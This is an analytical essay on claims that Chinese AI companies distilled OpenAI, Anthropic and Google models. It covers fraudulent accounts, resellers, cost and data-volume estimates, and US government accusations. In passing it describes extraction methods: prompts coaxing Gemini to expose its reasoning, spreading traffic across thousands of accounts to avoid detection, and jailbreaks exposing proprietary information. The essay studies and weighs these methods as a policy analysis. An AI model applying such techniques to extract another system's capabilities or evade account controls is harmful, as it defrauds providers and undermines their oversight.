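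Observers also suspected that DeepSeek had distilled Google's Gemini to train R1-0528, its May 2025 update to R1. TheZvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, noted that DeepSeek's reputation for honesty rested on few data points, and that one of them, its claim not to have distilled other models, by then seemed questionable. The doubt is reasonable, but evidence about Gemini and the May update is only weak evidence about whether DeepSeek trained the January release on outputs from OpenAI's models.

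Officials' statements might count as independent evidence if the officials had seen intelligence that the public hasn't, as Sacks may have. But the House committee relied largely on what American AI companies told it, including OpenAI's account. Mahmood writes that independent reporting corroborated the finding, but cites two press articles from January 2025, one about OpenAI's investigation and the other reporting Sacks's remark. The same few claims have thus passed from OpenAI to the press and Congress and back, and the repetition can make them look better supported than they are.

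Mahmood also makes a circumstantial argument. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023, and he thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. Distillation would produce a gap like that, but so would reading American research and reproducing it with fewer chips.

### DeepSeek's published reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). In exchanges with referees that the journal released with the paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

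DeepSeek gives a more detailed denial in the paper's supplementary information (2025). It writes that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. The company says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the last stretch of the base model's training, and that all the data it used there came from crawling the web.

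DeepSeek also describes where each part of R1's own fine-tuning data came from. Fine-tuning began with a few thousand long reasoning traces, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. Mahmood cites the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, for the view that DeepSeek probably got a few thousand samples from OpenAI through a handful of accounts. According to the supplement, however, DeepSeek sampled the traces from R1-Zero, its model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and DeepSeek used V3 to polish the rest.

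The next batch was much larger, at 804,745 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1, again filtered for correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. The account is less clear about who wrote that fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 attributes much of it to the company's earlier models, but this leaves open where those models' own training data came from.

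DeepSeek's best evidence against the accusation is R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues trained this model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and a required format, yet it scored within two points of R1 on the AIME mathematics exam. If that account is accurate, reasoning traces copied from OpenAI's models could explain very little of R1's skill at competition mathematics.

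The later stages made a much bigger difference outside mathematics. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges which of two answers a user would prefer, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The grading, filtering and rewriting of data that OpenAI alleges would explain these improvements better than it would explain R1's mathematical performance. DeepSeek attributes the improvements to its own models and reward systems, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

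Peer review helped with some of this, but a method is easier to verify than the history of a dataset. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero but only samples of the data. A critic of the study complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence. A referee can check whether the description is consistent and whether the method could work, but not whether some of the 804,745 samples came from another source.

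### The $5.6 million figure

The accusation attracted so much attention partly because DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost. The figure of $5.6 million comes from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later published R1's additional cost, $294,000, on the same basis:

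| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

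The $5.6 million excludes salaries, chip purchases, and all the earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek said at the time, but many people compared it with American companies' total spending. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* describes how OpenAI, Microsoft and Sacks then attributed the difference to distillation. The article's main complaint is that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work without permission. That may affect how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but it doesn't change what DeepSeek did.

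Distillation can't explain the largest item in the table. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the initial training needed roughly

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours that comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, around a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. This is an ordinary rate for a well-run project. The number of chip-hours is therefore plausible whoever wrote the training text. R1's fine-tuning samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, which is 0.03% of what the base model had read. Even if OpenAI's models had written every one of them, the bill for initial training would have been the same.

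If DeepSeek did distill, most of the savings would be in costs that the $5.6 million figure leaves out. Collecting a rival's answers can replace months of paying experts to write solutions, and having a finished model to compare against spares a developer some failed experiments. The allegation therefore matters most to people who took the figure as proof that a company could reach the frontier from scratch for that sum, because if it is true, OpenAI paid for some of the research. FDD also concludes that China relies on distillation to get around American restrictions on chip exports, but DeepSeek still needed nearly three million chip-hours for the runs in the table.

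### What OpenAI has not shown

OpenAI has not published the account records behind either of its accusations. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many exchanges DeepSeek's employees collected, which models they queried, or what they asked for. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory makes further claims about DeepSeek, but these don't replace the records.

No one has shown publicly that R1's fine-tuning data included OpenAI's answers. To test this, OpenAI would have to give a third party the answers it sent to the suspected accounts, and DeepSeek would have to provide all 804,745 samples, so that the third party could search for matching passages. Long exact matches with answers sent before January 2025 would be strong evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. Finding none would be less conclusive, since DeepSeek might have rewritten the answers or used OpenAI's models only as graders.

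Even a match wouldn't show how much R1 had gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the model again without the copied samples and compare the two versions. Mahmood has no doubt that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but he concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation is speeding up Chinese AI.

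## Anthropic's report of 16 million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI sent its memorandum to Congress, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and gave a separate figure for each company. With those figures, outsiders can estimate what the companies might have paid and how much training data they might have gained. OpenAI's accusation had not included enough detail for such estimates.

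### What each company asked for

| | Exchanges | Share of total | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

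DeepSeek's requests were the most varied relative to their number. It had Claude grade answers, write out reasoning, and suggest "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Moonshot began with a broad collection of tasks and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

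Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It compared internet addresses, looked for shared infrastructure and examined metadata, the information sent with a request besides its main text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers there. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

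A link to a named employee is much better evidence than a Chinese IP address, especially when the traffic passes through resellers. Anthropic doesn't explain what the metadata contained. It may have included file paths, which coding tools often send with a request and which can contain the user's name.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Switching is easy because each API request specifies which model to use. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so the speed alone is not evidence of distillation. But many supposedly unrelated accounts switching together would suggest that one operator controlled them.

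The switch could also have produced a lot of data quickly. If MiniMax had spread its 13 million exchanges evenly over 60 days (an assumed period, since Anthropic gives no dates), half of each day's traffic would be about 108,000 exchanges. At that rate, MiniMax would have needed about a day and a half to collect as many exchanges from the new model as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in total.

### Google's 100,000 prompts

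Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published earlier, on 12 February, describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google usually summarises Gemini's reasoning before customers see it. The prompts instructed Gemini to write its thinking in the main language of the user's question, and Google believes the sender wanted to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning traces.

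Google inferred the sender's aim from the wide variety of questions. But a company running a chatbot for Korean customers might attach the same instruction to every request, and its customers would also ask varied questions. Google presumably had more evidence than the one instruction it quoted. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

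Google attributed attempts to copy Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world, but didn't name a culprit or a country. It said it had seen no direct attacks on its models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google's account supports Anthropic's general claim that people try to copy models using the models' answers, but it adds no evidence against the three Chinese companies.

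### What the exchanges might have cost

Neither company published token counts or payments, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions. If Claude wrote an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, it would have written 32 billion tokens across 16 million exchanges. At $15 per million, the list price for output from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models at the time, those tokens would cost about $480,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost about $4,500.

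This leaves out the prompts, which customers also pay for, though at a lower rate. They can be much longer than the answers, because a coding agent typically sends the whole conversation so far with every new request. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, considers 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange plausible in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The table charges all of those tokens at the output price, so its last two columns are probably too high for a Sonnet model:

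| | 2,000 tokens per exchange | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $4,500 | $22,500 | $56,000 |
| Moonshot AI | $102,000 | $510,000 | $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | $390,000 | $1.95 million | $4.9 million |

Even the highest estimates add up to little more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The real payments could be lower if resellers offered discounts or the people behind the accounts used stolen cards. Price was therefore unlikely to stop any of the three companies. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which would not look unusual for a software developer.

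### How much training data that is

When a prompt asks a single question, one exchange can become one training example. *s1* used 1,000 examples to teach a model to reason at length. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets now contain about a million prompts. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens.

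By these standards, MiniMax and Moonshot collected a lot of data. Lambert estimates that they collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens combined, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses his lower assumption to estimate about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone.

Those estimates probably overstate the amount of distinct text, because an agent resends the earlier conversation with each request. If a software repair takes 50 exchanges, each adding 500 tokens, the finished record is 25,000 tokens long. But the 50 exchanges contain 637,500 tokens in total, an average of 12,750 each, which is within Lambert's range. If all of MiniMax's traffic looked like this, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 repairs and 6.5 billion distinct tokens. That is still a large collection, comparable to the more than 200,000 recorded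 runs in *Open-SWE-Traces*, but far below 100 billion tokens.

DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is small on any of these measures. If every exchange were a separate training example, the total would be about a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to distill R1. If each exchange instead graded one answer for reinforcement learning, the total would last about 293 training steps at the 512 answers per step DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained one model for more than 10,000 steps when it compared distillation with reinforcement learning.

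Lambert expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model, V4, and suspected that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. He thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader during a live training run, because it had spread its access over so many accounts. He thought it more likely that DeepSeek had run a small experiment or collected a first set of grades to train its own grader. That many well-chosen examples could still improve a particular skill, but they can't account for DeepSeek's general ability, and nobody can connect them to a particular release without dates.

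The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's February total. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot and 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. These totals are not counts of training examples either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training, while Zhipu (Z.ai) used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

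Larger totals also don't necessarily produce better models. Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but it calls its own evidence weak and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributes more to the final model, because the student model has to generate most of its own attempts. He adds that the most capable model is often not the best teacher, and that builders of open reasoning models have sometimes had more success with a smaller one. MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude may therefore have helped it less than one might expect.

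### What Anthropic left unproved

Anthropic published totals, a description of each campaign and one sample prompt, which it says only approximates the real ones. It said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released no request logs or account records and didn't name the companies that corroborated its findings. Outsiders therefore have to trust its attribution and its judgement about which exchanges to count.

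That judgement matters because ordinary use can also produce millions of exchanges. At a company with 200 engineers, coding agents making 1,000 requests a day per engineer would reach 13 million requests in 65 working days. Testing Claude six times on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, at 50 exchanges per problem, would produce 150,000 exchanges, as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that every distillation method it lists also has harmless uses and that this makes detection hard.

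The content of the prompts is stronger evidence of distillation than their number. Someone evaluating Claude wouldn't need it to make up the reasoning behind a finished answer, and an engineer repairing software wouldn't need to send thousands of near-identical requests about data analysis. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. But it also says one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and it doesn't explain how it separated the two. Some of the 16 million exchanges may therefore have had nothing to do with training. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, even ordinary use by these companies would have broken its rules.

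Anthropic also used the report to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a month after the Trump administration had formally allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, according to MyInd's *Anthropic alleges a massive distillation scheme by Chinese AI firms using Claude*. Some people had taken the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof that the restrictions weren't working. Anthropic replied that much of the progress came from American models, and that extracting their abilities at scale also required advanced chips.

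The second half of that argument is weak if it refers to the copying itself, because Anthropic's computers generate the answers and training on them takes little computation. Training a model the size of V3 on 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2% of the computation used for V3's initial training, and 400 billion tokens would take less than 3%. Chips matter far more for building the base model and for reinforcement learning. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) supports the restrictions better. It reports that DeepSeek released V4 late after trying and failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and went back to Nvidia's. Lambert adds that a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive, because buying answers lets a developer use someone else's computers. Chip restrictions could therefore slow Chinese developers and still increase their demand for Claude.

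### The charge of a double standard

Many people responded to Anthropic's complaint by pointing to its own record. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company settled a lawsuit in September 2025 with authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. It paid $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also faced a case over collecting text from Reddit. American developers generally defend such collection as fair use, the US copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

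The comparison is reasonable. In both disputes, a developer trained a model on material without the owner's consent, and the owner also objects to how the developer got it, through pirate libraries in one case and false accounts in the other. Anthropic can't easily argue that training on other people's work without permission is always wrong, but it can still object to fraud, as the authors could object to piracy.

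Critics also say that American developers learn from one another's models. The best evidence is Elon Musk's testimony on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. Savitt asked whether that meant yes, and Musk said, "Partly." When Savitt asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way, Musk said it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI".

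Musk's admission is vague, since he didn't say which models xAI had used, when, or how much of their output went into its own model, Grok. Validation can also mean checking a finished model against a rival's, which involves no training. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that people in the industry had long assumed American companies distilled one another's models, and treats the testimony as confirmation in one case. Musk's remark about everyone else is weaker evidence, since he was defending his own company and gave no examples. After Anthropic's February report, he had mocked the company over its settlement with authors, according to TechRound.

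Lambert writes that API terms had long forbidden using a model's answers to build competing models, which worried academics and builders of open models in the United States in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded in 2024, and he knows of no action against smaller American developers over this practice.

Epoch AI says it has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but isn't sure what to make of them. Even if the suggestions are true, the two cases may differ, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation.

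Chinese officials and commentators have made the same charge. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the ministry's response to American accusations about Kimi K3 in July 2026. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but said that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both statements can be true only if Chinese companies distill other models, such as their own. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calling Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation.

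The accusers reply that they object to the lack of permission and the deception, not to distillation itself. The Frontier Model Forum uses "adversarial" for copying that often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic now defines illicit distillation as an unauthorized campaign that is covert and "industrial-scale", and that typically relies on fake accounts and stolen cards or credentials.

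This focus on secrecy answers the claim that Anthropic condemns others for a technique it uses itself, and using stolen credentials is wrong whatever the user does with the answers. But the emphasis on secrecy affects Chinese companies more, because Anthropic won't sell to them. An American rival can open an account in its own name and train on the answers, which breaches the same terms but needs no false identity. Anthropic says it excludes China for national security reasons, which may justify treating the buyers differently even when they train on the answers in the same way. Google, by contrast, treats any distillation of Gemini without permission as a violation of its terms and includes researchers among those it accuses.

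## The resale of American models in China

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, so students who want help with a programming assignment and companies that want training data can end up buying from the same reseller. China is therefore a rough test of what happens when many people want American models but have almost no legal way to buy them.

### Who refuses to sell, and why

OpenAI blocks API use from China, and Google doesn't offer the Gemini API there. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described gaps in both policies in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, published in June 2025. Microsoft still sold OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses through its Azure cloud, from data centres abroad, and customers could apparently reach Gemini through other companies.

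Anthropic already barred companies based in China, but it let their subsidiaries in supported countries buy Claude. On 4 September 2025 it barred those subsidiaries too, along with any other organisation more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions. RTÉ described the rule as an industry first, and The Decoder reported that it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

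Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. Those companies might build applications that end up serving the military, and they might use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. Because distillation is only one of these concerns, Anthropic might keep the ban even if the ban did nothing to stop distillers.

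Legal access would also depend on the Chinese government. It has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but its internet filters block the other American models as well. Its rules also forbid offering an AI service without registration and a security assessment. Qian found that the authorities rarely enforce these rules against small sellers.

### What resellers charge

A reseller, or "transfer station", passes its customers' requests to an American model through its own accounts and sends back the answers. Customers pay in yuan. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers, as well as companies and smaller resellers that buy wholesale.

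Most of what they buy costs far less than it would from the developer. The table uses prices from Qian's two articles and from Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar where the source gives only yuan:

| Offer | Official price | Resale price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine Claude Pro account, one month (2025) | $20 | $27 | +35% |
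| Claude Pro through a reseller's own site, one month (2025) | $20 | $9 | −55% |
| API tokens at the usual rate (2025 and 2026) | $1 | $0.14 | −86% |
| One package of Claude credit (June 2026) | $3,333 | $61 | −98% |

Lenhard's figure of 0.13 for the last offer is the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of usage, since the package cost 425 yuan. Lenhard describes it as $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which can't be right.

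Only the genuine account costs more than Anthropic charges, and the extra $7 is roughly what a buyer paid to get around the ban. Everything else is cheap, which is part of the resellers' appeal. Qian attributes the low prices to practices such as collecting free trial credit, reselling other people's unused allowances and exploiting university and company discounts. An unknown number of accounts are paid for with stolen cards, which costs the reseller almost nothing.

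Some resellers also save money by substituting cheaper models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three resellers. Eleven failed a test of whether the answers came from the advertised model, and three more differed substantially from it. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. These tests give probabilities rather than proof, and they cover only three of the 17 services the paper identified. A company that bought answers this way to train a model could pay for Claude and get answers from a much weaker model.

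### How big the trade is

The most often quoted figures come from the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026). The committee found that the wholesaler Chatfire handled more than $1 million of API usage a day and supplied over 70 smaller resellers. Another reseller, BianXie AI, had more than 20,000 customers. A third, CloseAI, listed Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities as customers and advertised "model distillation training" as a use for its service.

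According to its notes, the committee took all of this from the resellers' own websites. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and a customer list doesn't show what each customer bought. The committee also cites 50,000 transactions for Claude on the shopping site Taobao. That number comes from Qian's 2025 article, which attributes the transactions to the single most popular seller. The committee says it has not confirmed whether the American developers knew about each service it names.

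If Chatfire's claim is true, however, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 could easily fit within the volume of ordinary resale. At $15 per million tokens and 2,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, $1 million a day pays for between 2.7 million and 33 million exchanges. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported would then equal half a day to six days of one wholesaler's traffic, though Chatfire's total also covers other developers' models.

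Press accounts describe the trade but offer few measurements of it. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of 80,000 in its headline and "over 10,800" in its summary, presumably because the two count different things. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use may be Chinese traffic, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies.

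The best evidence of ordinary demand comes from published research, because it doesn't depend on what sellers say about themselves. In code released with papers from two 2024 conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that used a language-model API, 21 of which sent requests to a reseller. A wider search found 187 papers that had used a reseller, most of them by authors at institutions in China and other places with restricted access.

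Large companies have gained access in other ways. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a Financial Times report that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that ByteDance also got around the rules. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. This use may have nothing to do with distillation.

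### Why closing accounts achieves little

Suppose a reseller spreads a million requests a day evenly across 1,000 accounts. One customer is collecting training data and sends 50,000 of those requests, and programmers and students send the other 950,000. Each account carries 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them for training. Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts and network addresses, but not the customers behind them. If it closes an account, it cuts off 19 ordinary requests for every one it wanted to stop, and the reseller moves the account's traffic to another account.

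Resellers can replace an account quickly. Different businesses obtain accounts, run the resale service and find customers, so closing one operation leaves the others intact, and Qian reports that a new one can be running within hours. CloseAI's price list includes a "ban cost" alongside its card fees. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that resellers earn more when their customers use more, so they have an incentive to welcome distillers.

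Shared subscriptions make the traffic even harder to interpret. The limits on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allow far more usage than $200 would buy through the API. If, hypothetically, the plan allowed $2,000 worth of API usage, a reseller with enough customers to use it all would pay 10 cents for each dollar of usage. That is close to the usual resale price, so some resellers could offer these prices without stealing anything.

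The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams to save money. The agencies advise American companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, but legitimate use of coding agents can also be heavy.

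### Buying other people's conversations

A reseller can keep a copy of everything that passes through its server. Records of coding agents are especially useful for training because they contain real engineering problems, the steps the model took, and often the user's confirmation that the result worked. An AI company that buys these records never contacts Anthropic, so it has no account for Anthropic to close. The prompts don't look suspicious either, because they came from people who wanted their software fixed.

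It is unclear how often this happens. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their money from the records, but Qian could not verify whether resellers systematically sell them or who buys them. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning outputs, with no clear origin, circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They may have come from resellers, but anyone with an account could have made them.

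The claim that records pay for the discount is also doubtful. A reseller that bought tokens at full price and sold them at the usual 14 cents on the dollar would lose 86 cents on every dollar of usage and have to recover that by selling the records. But an AI company could send its own prompts through the same reseller for 14 cents, so it has little reason to pay 86 cents for records of someone else's prompts. Selling the same records to many buyers might cover the loss. More likely, cheap accounts explain most of the discount and the records are extra income. Lawfare similarly calls the records a by-product of the trade.

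The House committee goes further, saying that the state-owned networks carrying resellers' traffic funnel "exploitable data directly to Chinese labs". Its sources are pages from resellers and hosting companies about the networks they use, which don't show that any AI company received the data.

Bought records also have drawbacks as training data. The buyer can't choose the subjects, so a company that wants a particular skill still has a reason to send its own prompts. Some answers may come from a substituted model, and the records don't include Claude's raw reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't return to anyone.

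### Would legal access expose distillers?

One view is that American developers created the distillers' cover. If Chinese universities and companies could buy Claude under their own names, most ordinary customers would leave the resellers, and the remaining traffic would be much more suspicious. In the example above, training requests make up 5% of the reseller's traffic. If 90% of the ordinary requests moved to legal accounts, that share would rise to about a third. Anthropic would also know who its new customers were and could enforce its contract against them.

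This depends on whether customers would pay the official price, which is about seven times the usual resale rate. If only 20% of the ordinary requests moved to official access, the distiller's share of the remaining requests would rise from 5% to about 6%, and the distiller would be almost as hard to detect as before.

The opposing view is that distillers would avoid any checks because they have the most to hide. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks on behalf of account sellers. Prices also suggest that tighter rules have had little effect so far. Qian gives the usual rate as 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens in both June 2025 and May 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned subsidiaries and began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie. If these measures had made accounts scarce, the rate should have risen, unless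 resellers compensated by substituting cheaper models more often.

Legal access could also give distillers more material. A Chinese developer whose engineers used Claude openly could save every session and train on the records without sending any unusual prompts. Anthropic's terms would forbid this, but the company would have trouble proving that it had happened. Musk, for example, admitted xAI's distillation only under questioning in court.

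The evidence for evasion is stronger, but it doesn't settle whether distillers would be easier to find once other customers had left the resellers. Anthropic probably has records that would answer some of this. Until it banned them in September 2025, Chinese-owned subsidiaries could buy Claude in supported countries under their own names. If they used it heavily for distillation, legal access added volume without deterring anyone. If they used it mostly for ordinary programming, and that work moved to resellers after the ban, the ban made distillers harder to find. Anthropic hasn't published figures for either.

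A trial would be more informative. Anthropic could sell verified access at the official price to a few Chinese universities, and outsiders could then repeat Zhang and colleagues' search of published code to see whether researchers there stopped using resellers. The same search in countries where Claude is already sold would show how many people use resellers only because they are cheaper.

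## The US government's accusations against six Chinese companies

Until April 2026, the public case against Chinese developers came almost entirely from American AI companies and from politicians who repeated those companies' claims. Between April and September, the US government made three accusations of its own. The later two name specific models, so outsiders can at least check those accusations against public release dates.

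### The April memorandum

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, run by entities mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as saying that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that expose proprietary information.

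Kratsios didn't name any company (Defense One, 2026). Soon afterwards, the State Department accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable that TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes. Anthropic had accused the same three in February and had counted about 24,000 false accounts. Kratsios may also have had intelligence, but nothing he made public goes much beyond what US companies had already disclosed.

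He was fairly dismissive of the results. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises his view that the copies don't fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on select benchmarks at a lower cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes his argument that, as detection improves, developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. Distillers can also deliberately strip out safeguards, as he wrote, but the experiments with student models suggest that safeguards often weaken without anyone intending it.

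### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this strong for another six months, according to Fortune (2026). K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for switching quickly between methods of access. Kratsios added that the company trained its models on GB300 servers that it had either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand. US export rules bar these advanced Nvidia servers from China.

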